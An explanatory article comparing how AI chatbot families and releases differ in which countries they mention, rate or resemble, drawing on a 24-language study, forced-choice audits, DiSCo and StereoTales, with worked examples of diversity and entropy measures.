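# Do AI model families and successive releases differ in which countries they represent?

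## What does it mean to say that a chatbot represents countries unequally?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. People often ask chatbots about food, manners, holidays or history without saying which country they mean, and the answers tend to feature a fairly small group of countries. Representation skew is the unevenness in how often countries appear in such answers. It may differ between one developer's models and another's, or between an older model and its replacement.

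An open question, in the sense used here, names no country but has an answer for many. One example is "What foods are for daily meal?", one of 1,320 questions that Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) put to eight models in 24 languages for *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* Any answer to it reflects particular places. Rice, miso soup and grilled fish make a daily meal in Japan, and beans with tortillas make one in Mexico. A model can describe cereal and toast without naming a country, but that breakfast is still typical of only some countries. An answer that covers five countries still leaves out most of the world's nearly two hundred.

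To prevent vague answers, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues added this instruction after each question: "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." A second language model, called the judge model, then listed up to five countries or regions that each answer referred to.

The skew also appears without any such instruction. *CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had three models finish sentences like "For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". It compared the foods, clothes and songs in the completions with those the same models produced when the prompt gave the neighbour a nationality. When the prompt gave no nationality, the completions had the most items in common with those for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. The method is loose, since one dish can count for several countries.

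A chatbot can represent countries unequally even when every answer it gives is correct. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that whether variation in a model's output is good or bad depends on the task. It also says that a question about the capital of France should get the same answer every time, while a question with many reasonable answers should not. "Name a country, please" has close to two hundred correct answers. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.1 this prompt 200 times, with the randomness of the output set low, and got Japan 168 times. When they changed the wording to "Please name a country", the most common answer was Canada, with 104. The skew exists only across many answers, so nobody can see it from a single chat.

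### Mentions, ratings and values

Janowicz and colleagues point out that "representation" can refer to how a system portrays a thing or to how much space it gives that thing. Research on countries and chatbots often conflates three questions: which countries appear in the answers, which countries the model favours in its ratings or choices, and whose values the answers resemble.

*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026), the largest study of ratings, put 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It used a forced-choice test, in which the model must pick one of the listed options, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" Each question was run on every pair of 197 countries in both orders, which takes 38,612 queries. A country gained a point when the model picked it in both orders and lost one when the model picked it in neither. France came first for bread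 and for "artsy" people. Chad came last for "smarter" people, and most of Africa was near the bottom.

That is evidence about esteem, but it cannot show which countries a model mentions without being asked, because the design includes every country in exactly 392 queries per comparison.

Values are harder to observe than mentions or ratings. Researchers usually give the model a survey written for people and see which country's average answers are closest to the model's. Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models this way for *The American Ghost in the Machine*, and most were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected value questionnaires from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with the priorities those people applied to concrete situations.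 The questionnaires predicted the priorities only weakly. If that holds for people, a model's survey answers are probably also a poor guide to what it will say about concrete situations.

A model can mention a country often without reflecting its people's values. For example, it could bring up Japanese food constantly and still give American answers about hierarchy at work. Most of the models in the 24-language study name Japan more often than any other country, leaving aside countries where the language of the question is official. Yet Luther and Brown found that models had trouble matching Japanese survey answers even when the prompt told them to answer as Japanese people would. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only an illustration.

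Factual knowledge is also a separate matter. A model could hold many correct facts about Ethiopia but produce them only when a user names the country. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation*, a review by Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), cites a test of 20 models in which the error rate on country statistics was 1.5 times higher for sub-Saharan Africa than for North America.

The comparison of model families below is about mentions, with ratings and values as supporting evidence. The case that a family leans toward certain countries would be stronger if it leaned the same way on all three measures than if it did so on mentions alone. If a family ranked differently on each measure, that would not refute any of them.

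### Families, versions and training

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Alibaba's Qwen. A generation is a major numbered release within a family, so OLMo-3 is the generation after OLMo-2. Developers usually sell several models at once, from small and cheap to large and expensive, and a model's place in that range is its tier. The "mini" in gpt-4o-mini and the "haiku" in claude-3.5-haiku mark a low tier.

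The version is the exact model tested, including its size and release date. For example, Qwen2.5 includes versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI gives some of its models a date stamp, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. All measurements are of versions, so a statement such as "Claude mentions more countries than GPT" is shorthand for a result about, say, claude-3.5-haiku and gpt-4o-mini. Extending that result to the rest of either family requires separate evidence.

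These models are all trained in several steps, and the skew could enter at any of them. In the first step, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, mostly web pages. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to answer questions. Given the question about daily meals, it may continue with a second question or with something like a travel blog.

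The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example questions paired with good answers. After that, developers usually train on preferences or rewards. In preference training, people or other models compare several answers, and the model is trained to produce answers like the preferred ones. In reward training, the model's answers receive scores, for instance from a program that checks a mathematical result. The finished assistant is called the instruct model.

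*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examined a public dataset for each stage of training. CulturaX, for pretraining, consists of filtered web pages in many languages. Dolci Instruct, for supervised fine-tuning, consists of instructions partly written by other models. UltraFeedback contains user prompts and an AI's ratings of the responses, and OpenThoughts contains reasoning problems, most of them mathematical. The cultural content of these datasets is very different, so it matters which stage most influences a chatbot's answer to a question about dinner, for example.

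For most commercial model families, outsiders can access only the finished assistant. OLMo is an exception because its developer publishes the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the final model. Researchers can ask all three the same questions and see at which stage the answers change.

### Counting countries

The simplest measure is the raw count, the number of answers that mention each country. Raw counts are easy to interpret and show which country a model mentions most. They are harder to compare across models, because a model's total number of mentions changes if it declines to answer or names several countries at once.

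The diversity score is the number of different countries or regions that a model mentions across a set of answers. A country mentioned once counts as much as one mentioned 500 times. The score tends to rise with the number of answers, so it is comparable only between models that answered the same questions.

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the mentions are spread. If p is a country's share of all mentions and K is the number of countries in the calculation, then

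H = −Σ p ln p / ln K

where the sum runs over the countries and ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction is Shannon entropy, which is larger when it is harder to guess which country the next mention will be. It reaches its maximum, ln K, when all shares are equal, so dividing by ln K puts the result on a scale from 0 (one country takes everything) to 1 (equal shares).

Suppose a model mentions four countries with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. The leading country contributes 0.7 × 0.357, or 0.25, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.23, for a total of 0.94. Dividing this by ln 4, which is 1.386, gives a normalised entropy of about 0.68. If each country had a 25 per cent share, the total would be 1.386 and the normalised entropy exactly 1.

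Entropy depends on the countries' shares, not on which country has which share. If the country with 70 per cent is Japan in one model and the United States in another, both models score 0.68. Janowicz and colleagues report a similar case, in which GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 replies to "Name a country, please", while GPT-5 mostly named Japan and named Brazil only 4 times. Two models can be about equally lopsided and still favour different countries, so comparing which countries they represent requires the counts as well as the entropy.

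A less obvious problem is that setting K to the number of countries each model mentions inflates the score of a model that mentions few. Suppose model A spreads its mentions equally over four countries, while model B mentions ten, with 40 per cent going to one and the rest split equally among the other nine. If K is each model's own count, A scores 1 and B scores 0.86, so A looks more even. If K is ten for both, B still scores 0.86 but A falls to 0.60.

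The choice of K may change which version of a model ranks as more even in published results. In the tables of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, the base version of Gemma-2-27b, an open model from Google, mentions 80 countries or regions with an entropy of 0.77, and the instruct version mentions 154 with an entropy of 0.73. They describe the measure as evenness "across those referenced entities", which suggests that K is each version's own count. If so, the entropies before division are 0.77 × ln 80 = 3.37 for the base version and 0.73 × ln 154 = 3.68 for the instruct version, so the instruct version is more even with any common K. The ranking does not reverse for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, which goes from 109 countries at 0.78 to 174 at 0.66. Its instruct version is less even under either convention (3.40 before division, against 3.66 for the base version).

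One way round the problem is to avoid dividing at all. Liu and colleagues recommend a set of measures from ecology, the Hill numbers, which express diversity as an equivalent number of equally common places:

D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

The setting q controls how much rare places count. At q = 0 the result is the number of places. As q approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of Shannon entropy, and at q = 2 it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For the model with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the three values are 4, about 2.6 and about 1.9. The value of 2.6 means that the model's mentions are as varied as if it used 2.6 countries equally often. On that scale the two Gemma versions score roughly 29 and 40.

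All these measures treat any two countries as equally different. A model that divides its answers equally between France, Italy, Germany and Britain scores the same as one that divides them equally between Japan, Nigeria, Brazil and India. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) addresses a smaller version of this problem in AI pictures of Vienna. It gives less credit for a second landmark that resembles the first, such as another church. The same correction could work for countries, but someone would have to decide how similar each pair of countries is.

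### What would a fair share look like?

Liu and colleagues define bias as a systematic deviation from a reference distribution, but do not settle how diverse the places should be expected to be. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), which studies demographic groups in generated text rather than countries, distinguishes a reference from a target. A reference describes what some population looks like, and a target is what the outputs ought to look like. Using a reference as the target requires an argument for why that population is the relevant one. For countries, there are at least four possible references.

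The first is an equal share for each country. This is implicit in normalised entropy, where a score of 1 means that all countries appear equally often. With 197 countries, each would get about half a per cent, so the Marshall Islands, with fewer than 50,000 people, would appear as often as India. That seems odd as a description of how the world eats, but less odd for someone who wants a tour of the world's cuisines.

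The obvious alternative to equal shares is to divide mentions by population, which would give India nearly 18 per cent and Japan about 1.5 per cent. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a study of image generators, leaves the user to specify even shares, proportional shares or a blend of the two.

A third standard is the amount of written text, on the reasoning that a model can only reflect what people have written. The result depends heavily on whether one counts the language of a text or the places it is about. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues list each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. Japanese, with 126 million speakers, makes up 5.2 per cent of it, while Hindi, with 609 million, makes up 0.19 per cent. But when Sahu and colleagues tagged the places that cultural web text is about, India came first overall. Their sample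 may exaggerate India's lead, because it took 10,000 documents from each language other than English, which favours a country with many written languages. Within the English documents alone, the United States had 18 per cent of the cultural text and India had 8 per cent, which was still more than Britain, Australia or Canada.

Even if text share helps explain why a model represents countries unequally, it has a weakness as a standard of fairness. Kerche and colleagues trace the imbalance in digital text to the centuries in which Europe and North America printed most of the world's maps, books and reference works. A model that exactly reproduced the proportions in that text would preserve the imbalance.

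The last candidate is relevance to the person asking. Someone who asks in Greek about daily meals may well want to hear about Greece, and a model that always answered with Greek food could still satisfy that user despite having an entropy of 0. By this standard, a high rate of own-country references (mentions of a country where the language of the question is an official language) can be good. Dhingra describes the general pattern, in which answers should vary between users but stay fairly consistent for each user. However, language is a crude guide to what a user needs. Someone asking in Spanish could want to hear about Spain, Peru or Mexico, and a question in English gives very little indication of which country is relevant.

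These standards lead to different conclusions even in simple cases. Suppose a model, asked in English, gives Japan and India 4 per cent of its mentions each.

| Standard | Share it implies for Japan | Share it implies for India | Verdict on 4% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per country | 0.5% | 0.5% | Both too high |
| Population | about 1.5% | about 18% | Japan too high, India too low |
| Web text in Japanese or Hindi | 5.2% | 0.2% | Japan too low, India too high |
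| English cultural web text about the country | under 3.4% | about 8% | Japan too high, India too low |
| Relevance to the user | depends on the user | depends on the user | No single verdict |

The row for Japanese and Hindi is unfair to India, where people also write a lot in English and in other Indian languages. But a researcher who used language as a stand-in for country would get that result.

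A model can also represent countries unequally in how it describes them, even if it mentions them equally often. Li and colleagues hold that a fair model should not treat any culture as the default. When they asked GPT-4 about the clothing of neighbours from African, Central Asian and South Asian countries, nearly all of its completions contained the word "traditional" or the name of the culture. Such wording was much less common for English-speaking countries.

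Comparing two families does not require choosing among these standards. Counting is enough to show whether one model mentions Japan more often than another, or whether a new release mentions more countries than the old one did. A standard is necessary for judging whether a change is an improvement. For example, a release that moved mentions from Japan to Iceland could raise the entropy score while making the distribution of mentions less like that of the world's population.

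## How do model families compare on the same open questions?

The most direct comparison is the 24-language study by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, who tested one model from each of eight developers. The models differ a good deal in which foreign country they mention most. Qwen names Japan almost four times as often as the United States, while Command-R, from the Canadian company Cohere, names the United States more than twice as often as Japan. It is less clear whether these differences apply to whole model families or only to the versions tested.

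### The questions and the judge

The researchers merged the topics of earlier cultural tests into 66 subtopics under eleven headings. GPT-5.1 helped draft questions on each, and people then removed repetitions and accidental clues to a location. That left 1,320 questions, an average of 20 per subtopic. They cover food and festivals as well as legal traditions, public health, borders and trade. The models answered them in languages ranging from English, with about 1.5 billion speakers, to Basque, with 800,000. Across all the languages, each model had 31,680 questions to answer, and the eight together had about 253,000.

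All the models ran on their default settings. The judge model, gpt-4o-mini, had instructions to list the nations, countries or states that each answer explicitly refers to, and not to guess from general knowledge or stereotypes. An answer that describes miso soup and grilled fish but never mentions Japan could therefore count as a non-answer.

To check the judge, the researchers reviewed 264 items by hand, one for each subtopic in each of English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque. Their published percentages imply that the judge got 260 right (98 per cent). On a stricter test that also required it to report the specific region if an answer named one, it got 251 right (95 per cent). Nine of the 13 errors on the stricter test were in Basque.

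Those rates probably make the judge look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used the same 264 items to choose the best-scoring of three wordings of its instructions. The four languages are also a narrow sample, since all use the Latin alphabet and three are languages of Spain. The researchers did not run this check for Amharic, Bengali, Hausa or Hindi, where the relative differences between models are largest.

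gpt-4o-mini is both the judge and the GPT model in the comparison. A model that grades essays may score its own style higher. Listing place names leaves much less room for this bias, but gpt-4o-mini might still interpret its own Hausa more easily than DeepSeek's and so record fewer non-answers for itself. Having another developer's model judge a sample of the answers would show whether this matters.

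### Answers about the asker's own country

The language of the question strongly affects which country a model picks. Own-country references range from 43 to 78 per cent across models. Comparisons between other countries, such as Japan and the United States, cover only the mentions that remain after excluding these references.

The researchers calculated these percentages by dividing own-country mentions by the number of questions. They are not quite shares of answers, because one answer can contain several mentions. Questions for which the judge found no country stay in the denominator, which lowers the percentage. For example, the eight models together have an own-country rate of 51 per cent in Hausa and 78 per cent in Swahili, but the judge found no country in 31 per cent of the Hausa answers. Leaving those out raises the Hausa rate to about 74 per cent.

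The rate also varies by language. It is 31 per cent in English, 36 in Russian and 48 in Chinese, but 79 in Sundanese (spoken in western Java) and 83 in Assamese (spoken mainly in north-eastern India).

Where a language has several home countries, one of them usually gets most of the mentions. Brazil gets 6,199 of the 7,719 own-country references in Portuguese, and Germany gets 6,927 of the 7,359 in German. The Spanish references are more mixed, with 41 per cent going to Mexico. In English, the United States gets 63 per cent, India 22 per cent and Britain 10 per cent. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and Eyal, 2026), which uses a different set of questions, also reports that when several countries share a language, models favour the ones with larger populations. So a model with a high own-country rate may still offer very little to someone asking from Mozambique or Austria.

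### Japan or the United States?

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also report how often each model mentions twelve countries, excluding own-country references. The ratios below are each model's mentions of Japan divided by its mentions of the United States. The last three columns show diversity scores, calculated separately for each language.

| Family | Version tested | Released | Mentions of Japan per mention of the US | Diversity, English | Diversity, Hindi | Diversity, average of 24 languages |
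|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | qwen3-next-80b-a3b-instruct | September 2025 | 3.9 | 152 | 47 | 79 |
| Llama (Meta) | llama-4-maverick | April 2025 | 2.5 | 135 | 58 | 102 |
| DeepSeek | deepseek-v3.2-exp | September 2025 | 2.1 | 165 | 107 | 116 |
| Magistral (Mistral) | magistral-small-2506 | June 2025 | 1.4 | 145 | 60 | 88 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | claude-3.5-haiku | late 2024 | 1.3 | 159 | 18 | 95 |
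| Gemini (Google) | gemini-2.5-flash | mid-2025 | 1.0 | 171 | 69 | 113 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | gpt-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.9 | 160 | 33 | 82 |
| Command-R (Cohere) | command-r-08-2024 | August 2024 | 0.45 | 170 | 52 | 120 |

Japan leads in five models and the United States in two, while Gemini mentions them about equally. The researchers also put the number of models that favour Japan at six, presumably counting Gemini, and 吳 (2026) repeats that number in the Taiwanese news report *AI也沉迷動漫？*.

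Neighbouring models in the table, such as Gemini and GPT or Claude and Magistral, are too close to rank with confidence. If Gemini mentioned each country 1,500 times, roughly the average for these models, chance would typically move its ratio by about 4 per cent in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger because the 24 translations of a question are likely to get related answers. But chance cannot plausibly explain the almost nine-fold gap between Qwen and Command-R.

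The way the totals are counted also tilts the ratios towards Japan. Each country's total excludes answers in its official languages, so the American total leaves out English and the Japanese total leaves out Japanese. The models mention the widest range of countries when answering in English, and those answers mention Japan 2,893 times, while answers in Japanese mention the United States only 736 times.

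A fairer comparison uses only the 22 languages that are official in neither country. Across all eight models, Japan then leads by 10,368 mentions to 8,782, a ratio of 1.18, compared with 1.39 in the published totals. If every model had the same mix of languages, this restriction would lower all the ratios in the table by about 15 per cent, to about 1.1 for Claude, 1.2 for Magistral and 0.85 for Gemini. These are only estimates, since the models' language mixes certainly differ. Still, Japan's lead looks secure in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, but small in Claude and Magistral.

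Most of what remains of Japan's overall lead comes from Chinese and Russian. In Chinese, the models mention Japan 2,064 times and the United States 1,460 times. In Russian, the figures are 1,423 and 657. The two countries are nearly tied across the remaining 20 languages, with 6,881 mentions for Japan and 6,665 for the United States. The split by language is also close. Japan leads in 12 of the 23 languages other than Japanese, including Arabic, French, German and Indonesian, and the United States leads in the other 11, including Hindi, Korean, Persian and Swahili.

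Whether this should count against Japan's lead depends on how much weight each language should get. The totals include as many questions in Basque as in Chinese, though Chinese has well over a thousand times as many speakers. Weighting the 22 languages by number of speakers raises the pooled ratio from 1.18 to about 1.4, mainly because of Chinese.

The English answers are the clearest evidence of a Japanese skew. The models mention Japan in about 27 per cent of them, the United States in about 19 per cent, India in 7 per cent and China in 3 per cent. The United States could be expected to come first, because it counts as a home country for English and came first in much earlier research on Western bias. In an appendix, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe the models' English answers as anchored mainly in the United States, but Japan is well ahead in their own totals.

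Across all languages other than Japanese, Japan appears in only about 5 per cent of answers. The study's title calls the models "obsessed" with Japanese culture. That description fits the English results much better than the Hindi ones, where Japan is mentioned 94 times in 10,560 answers.

Mentions also drop steeply through the rest of the ranking. Averaged over the languages where each country does not count as a home country, Japan gets 577 mentions, the United States 414, India 197, China 170 and France 153. Germany and Britain get around 90 each, Egypt 56 and Russia 33. Some of the smaller numbers reflect links between languages. In Galician, a close relative of Portuguese spoken in Spain, Brazil gets 292 mentions and Mexico 259, compared with 314 for Japan.

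### The gap between models depends on the language

The eight models look fairly similar in English, where their diversity scores run from 135 for Llama to 171 for Gemini, the narrowest spread in any of the 24 languages. In Hindi, the scores run from 18 for Claude to 107 for DeepSeek, nearly a six-fold difference. In Hausa, Magistral mentions 11 places, while Llama and DeepSeek each mention 86.

The order of the models also changes with the language. Claude has the lowest score in Hindi but the highest in German, with 150. Llama comes last in English and first in Bengali, Assamese and Amharic. Comparing these two models only in English would suggest that Claude is more varied, but in Bengali Llama has 116 places to Claude's 28.

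Some differences are more consistent across languages. Command-R has the highest score in 12 of the 24 languages. GPT scores below the eight-model average in every language except English, and Qwen does so in every language except Arabic and German. DeepSeek scores above the average in 20 languages.

In an analysis of variance of the 192 scores, one for each model in each language, the language of the question accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation and the model for only about 12 per cent. The remaining 18 per cent or so comes from particular pairings of model and language, such as Claude's low score in Hindi or Llama's high one in Assamese. The language someone writes in therefore predicts the variety of the answers better than the model they use. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues link the effect of language partly to the amount of web text available in each language.

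Own-country references also cause much of the variation between languages. In Hindi, own-country mentions and non-answers account for 87 per cent of the questions, which leaves around 180 answers per model in which another country could appear, compared with around 900 in English. These numbers are approximate because an answer can name more than one country, but with so few answers left, no model could easily reach 150 countries in Hindi.

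So Claude's score of 18 in Hindi may mean that it almost always answers about India, which need not be a fault if the aim is relevance to the user. The low score could also have a worse cause, such as Claude failing to name a place. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how often each model mentions India and how often it names no place when answering in Hindi, as well as its diversity score.

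The scores count regions and states as well as countries, so an answer about Catalonia may add to the total separately from one about Spain. Command-R's 188 places in Chinese probably include some regions, since 188 countries would be nearly every country in the world. A model that tends to write "Bavaria" where others write "Germany" would get a higher score without covering more of the world.

A model family's diversity score does not reliably indicate how often it names Japan relative to the United States. Qwen has the lowest average diversity and the highest ratio of Japan mentions to United States mentions, while Command-R has the highest diversity and the lowest ratio. But DeepSeek mentions nearly as many places as Command-R and still strongly favours one country, naming Japan twice as often as the United States. GPT's range is almost as narrow as Qwen's, yet it names the United States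 slightly more often than Japan.

### Differences by topic

吳 also reports that Japan is the most frequently mentioned foreign country in seven of the eleven topics, followed by the United States, India, China and France. The topics include religion and values, daily life, education, the arts, food and leisure, geography, politics, health, media, history and the economy, so Japan's prominence does not come only from food and pop culture. However, the count combines all the models, and a family that mentions Japan often overall may not do so on every topic.

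The mix of topics also affects the totals. The arts have nine subtopics, from dance to architecture, while health has four. At about 20 questions per subtopic, that makes roughly 180 questions on the arts and 80 on health. This favors countries that models associate with crafts and cinema over those they associate with medicine.

*Location Not Found* suggests that the balance between Japan and the United States could depend on which topics the questions cover. That study also used questions that name no place, and it scored how strongly models defaulted to the United States. The scores were between 0.23 and 0.30 for language and for subjects such as government and infrastructure, but 0.07 for leisure and culture, which included sports and retirement. If the same holds for the eight models here, more questions on government would probably have shifted the balance toward the United States,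 and more on food or festivals would probably have shifted it away. The two studies differ in design, so this is a guess about the direction of the effect, not its size.

### Could something other than the family explain the results?

The most obvious concern is that the study tells models to choose a place, which ordinary users rarely do. Without that instruction, a model asked about table manners could say that they vary, ask where the user lives, or compare several countries. The study therefore measures which place a model picks when it has to pick one. A family that usually asks for clarification would look the same as one that assumes the United States.

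Small changes of wording can also matter, as Janowicz and colleagues found when they rephrased their request to name a country. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did a limited check on three versions of OLMo. They replaced the usual chat format with a list of questions and answers, including two examples in which the answer starts by choosing a country. Japan, the United States and India remained prominent. This is some evidence that their prominence does not depend on the chat format, but both prompts told the model to choose, so the check did not test what happens without that instruction.

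The judge found no country for 4,815 of Command-R's 31,680 questions, or 15 per cent, against an average of about 5 per cent for the other seven models. These missing answers are very unlikely to hide a preference for Japan over the United States. The eight models average about 2,850 mentions of the two countries combined. If Command-R's total is typical, the United States leads Japan by around 1,080 mentions. To catch up, Japan would have to appear in 22 per cent of the missing answers and the United States in none of them, but Japan appears in only about 5 per cent of answers overall. The missing answers also don't explain why Command-R mentions so many places, since fewer usable answers should normally mean fewer places.

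The models' different ages are a more serious problem. The GPT, Command-R and Claude models date from 2024, and the other five from 2025. The three older models are among the four with the lowest ratios of Japan to the United States, and the two newest, from Qwen and DeepSeek, are among the three with the highest. If age had no effect, the three older models would all be in the lower half about 7 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of a trend, but it makes the comparison between families ambiguous. Qwen may mention Japan more than GPT does because of how Alibaba trains its models, or because the Qwen model is 14 months newer.

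Tier is also confounded with family. The GPT and Claude models are both low-tier versions, and Gemini Flash is below Gemini Pro. By contrast, Llama 4 Maverick was the largest Llama 4 model that Meta released, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was its developer's newest general-purpose model. Those two have ratios above 2, while the three lower-tier American models have ratios between 0.9 and 1.3. With only one version per family, there is no way to tell how much of that gap comes from tier.

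None of the eight models is a current flagship. 吳 presents the study's findings as applying to today's most advanced models, but the same article reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Both are much newer than the study's claude-3.5-haiku and gpt-4o-mini. A new comparison could put the same questions to models of similar age and tier from each developer, with at least two versions per family to show how much models vary within a family.

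The study's English-only tests of open models suggest that models of different sizes in the same family can differ widely. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 mentions Japan 489 times and the United States 247 times, while the 72-billion-parameter version mentions Japan 343 times and the United States 386 times. Testing only the larger model would have made Qwen appear to favour the United States.

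## Do other tests rank the families in the same order?

If Qwen models really lean towards Japan more than GPT models do, at least some sign of that should appear in other tests. Several studies have compared families by having models choose between countries, invent characters, fill in value surveys or give personal advice. The order of the families changes from one test to the next. Within each test, though, models from different developers mostly lean the same way, and what they lean towards depends on the task.

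### Choosing a country, or declining to

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored ten models on 100 forced-choice prompts. In one prompt, two equally talented football teams from Spain and India meet in a final, and the model has to name the winner in a single word. In another, airport security officers stop Ali from Pakistan and William from the UK, and the model has to say whose bag held harmless objects. The researchers, based at the Vishnu Institute of Technology in India, entered each prompt once per model in an ordinary chat window between July and September 2024. They sorted the 1,000 replies by hand.

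A model's score is the number of prompts on which it picked a region, divided by ten. GPT-3.5 scored highest at 9.5, followed by Llama 3 (7.8), Gemma 7B (6.9), Vicuna-13B (6.0), GPT-4o (5.8), Gemini 1.0 Pro (4.0), Claude 3 Opus (3.2), Gemini 1.5 Flash (3.1), Mistral 7B (2.6) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.5).

The researchers treat a high score as a sign of more bias, but the score doesn't depend on which region the model picked. A model that chose at random on every prompt would treat all regions equally and score 10. A model that declined 75 prompts and chose the richer country in the other 25 would score 2.5, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A low score therefore shows that a model often declines to choose, not that it is balanced.

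Families that decline more often still behave differently from the others, and declining is often the right response, because nobody can tell from a passport whose bag was harmless. A family might decline most of these prompts and still name Japan when told to choose a place, as in the 24-language study.

The scores do not give a clear order of families even on willingness to choose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which belong to the same family, are 3.7 points apart, more than the 3.3 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 prompts and one attempt at each, chance would typically move a score near 3 by about 0.45 points in either direction, so the bottom four models are too close to rank.

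Kerche and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT uses a similar format but records which country the model picks. According to a press release from the University of Kentucky, where one of the three researchers works, ChatGPT tended to pick the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia as "smarter", "happier" or "more innovative". The university also reports that ChatGPT's rankings of neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro closely followed existing social and racial divides.

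The audit provides the most detailed evidence on any one family, but it tested only gpt-4o-mini, so its results cannot show whether Claude, Qwen or even a larger GPT model would answer differently. Asking eight models ten of the country questions would take about 3.1 million queries, less than a sixth of the audit's 20.3 million, and would be far more useful for comparing families.

### Picking an answer without seeing the country

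*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) asks models to choose between answers that don't name a country. Its 304 questions cover food, family and leisure, and each comes with four answers from different regions. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options are eggs (tagged as American), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (Britain). The model must pick one without seeing the tags.

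The test covers twelve regions, so a model that treated them equally would pick each about 8.3 per cent of the time, after adjusting for how often each appears as an option. Across six models, British answers got 18.2 per cent of the picks and American answers 17.0 per cent. Chinese and South Korean answers got just under 10 per cent each, and Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers 3 per cent each. Japan is not one of the twelve, so the test cannot show whether the models that name Japan in open answers would also pick Japanese options.

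Part of the British and American lead may come from the tags. People eat eggs and toast for breakfast in many countries, so a model that picks them may be choosing the most widespread answer rather than favouring the United States or Britain.

Arora and colleagues measure each model's skew with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares. With twelve regions, this is ln 12 minus the Shannon entropy, so it is 0 when all regions have the same share. The table also gives results from two other tests. In the first, the researchers added a fact about each option to the prompt, shuffled the order of the facts, and measured the percentage of cases in which the model picked the same region every time. In the second, they told the model where the user lived and that the user wanted a locally appropriate answer, and measured how often it complied.

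| Model | Skew (0 = equal shares) | Same pick when facts are shuffled | Follows the user's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.197 | 67% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.189 | 63% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.151 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.145 | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.144 | 57% | 58% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.124 | 60% | 56% |

The differences in skew are small. All six models have a normalised entropy between 0.92 and 0.95, so their picks are about as varied as if they chose equally among ten of the twelve regions.

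The models also favour much the same regions. A calculation from the published shares gives an average skew of 0.158 for the six models and 0.148 for their pooled picks. If some models had leaned towards Britain and others towards China, pooling would have cancelled much of the skew. It removes only about 6 per cent, so nearly all of the skew is common to the six.

The remaining differences may have more to do with size than with family. The three models with the least skew are all small, and they also change their picks most often when the order of the facts changes. Inconsistent picks can make a model look fair in this design, because the researchers rotate the options so that each region takes each position equally often. A model that always picked option A would therefore get a perfect score of 0. GPT-5.4 Nano picked the option whose fact came first 42 per cent of the time, against 25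 per cent expected by chance. This tendency could partly explain its low skew, although the shuffling test used longer prompts than the main test.

Five of these families also appear in the 24-language study, where their order is exactly reversed. DeepSeek named the most places on average across the languages, followed by Llama, Claude, GPT and Qwen. In DiSCo, DeepSeek is the least even of the five and Qwen the most. The reversal is less striking because Claude, GPT and Qwen are only 0.007 apart in DiSCo, the tests used different model versions, and DiSCo is only in English. On the English questions of the 24-language study, Llama named the fewest places, so the order there is not an exact reversal. Even so, neither test's results confirm the other's order.

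### Where do invented characters come from?

Stories give very different results from questions about customs. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models from ten developers write stories of about 200 words. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as being a senior or having a high income, and one situation, such as playing chess or arguing with a coworker. The model decided everything else. The 79 traits and 36 situations made 2,844 combinations, and each model wrote a story for every combination in each of ten languages, for a total of about 650,000 stories across all models. Three language models then read every story and recorded the main character's traits, including region of origin.

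In the English stories, 37 per cent of the characters with a recorded origin come from Latin America, 33 per cent from North America, 7 per cent from South Asia, 4 per cent from Europe and 2.5 per cent from East Asia. About half of the East Asian characters were requested in the prompt, because "from East Asia" was one of the 79 traits and appeared in 36 of the 2,844 prompts.

Japan appeared in about 27 per cent of the English answers in the 24-language study. Here the whole of East Asia, including China and Korea, barely appears in the English answers. Its share is also low in the other eight languages apart from Chinese, at between 1.4 and 1.9 per cent.

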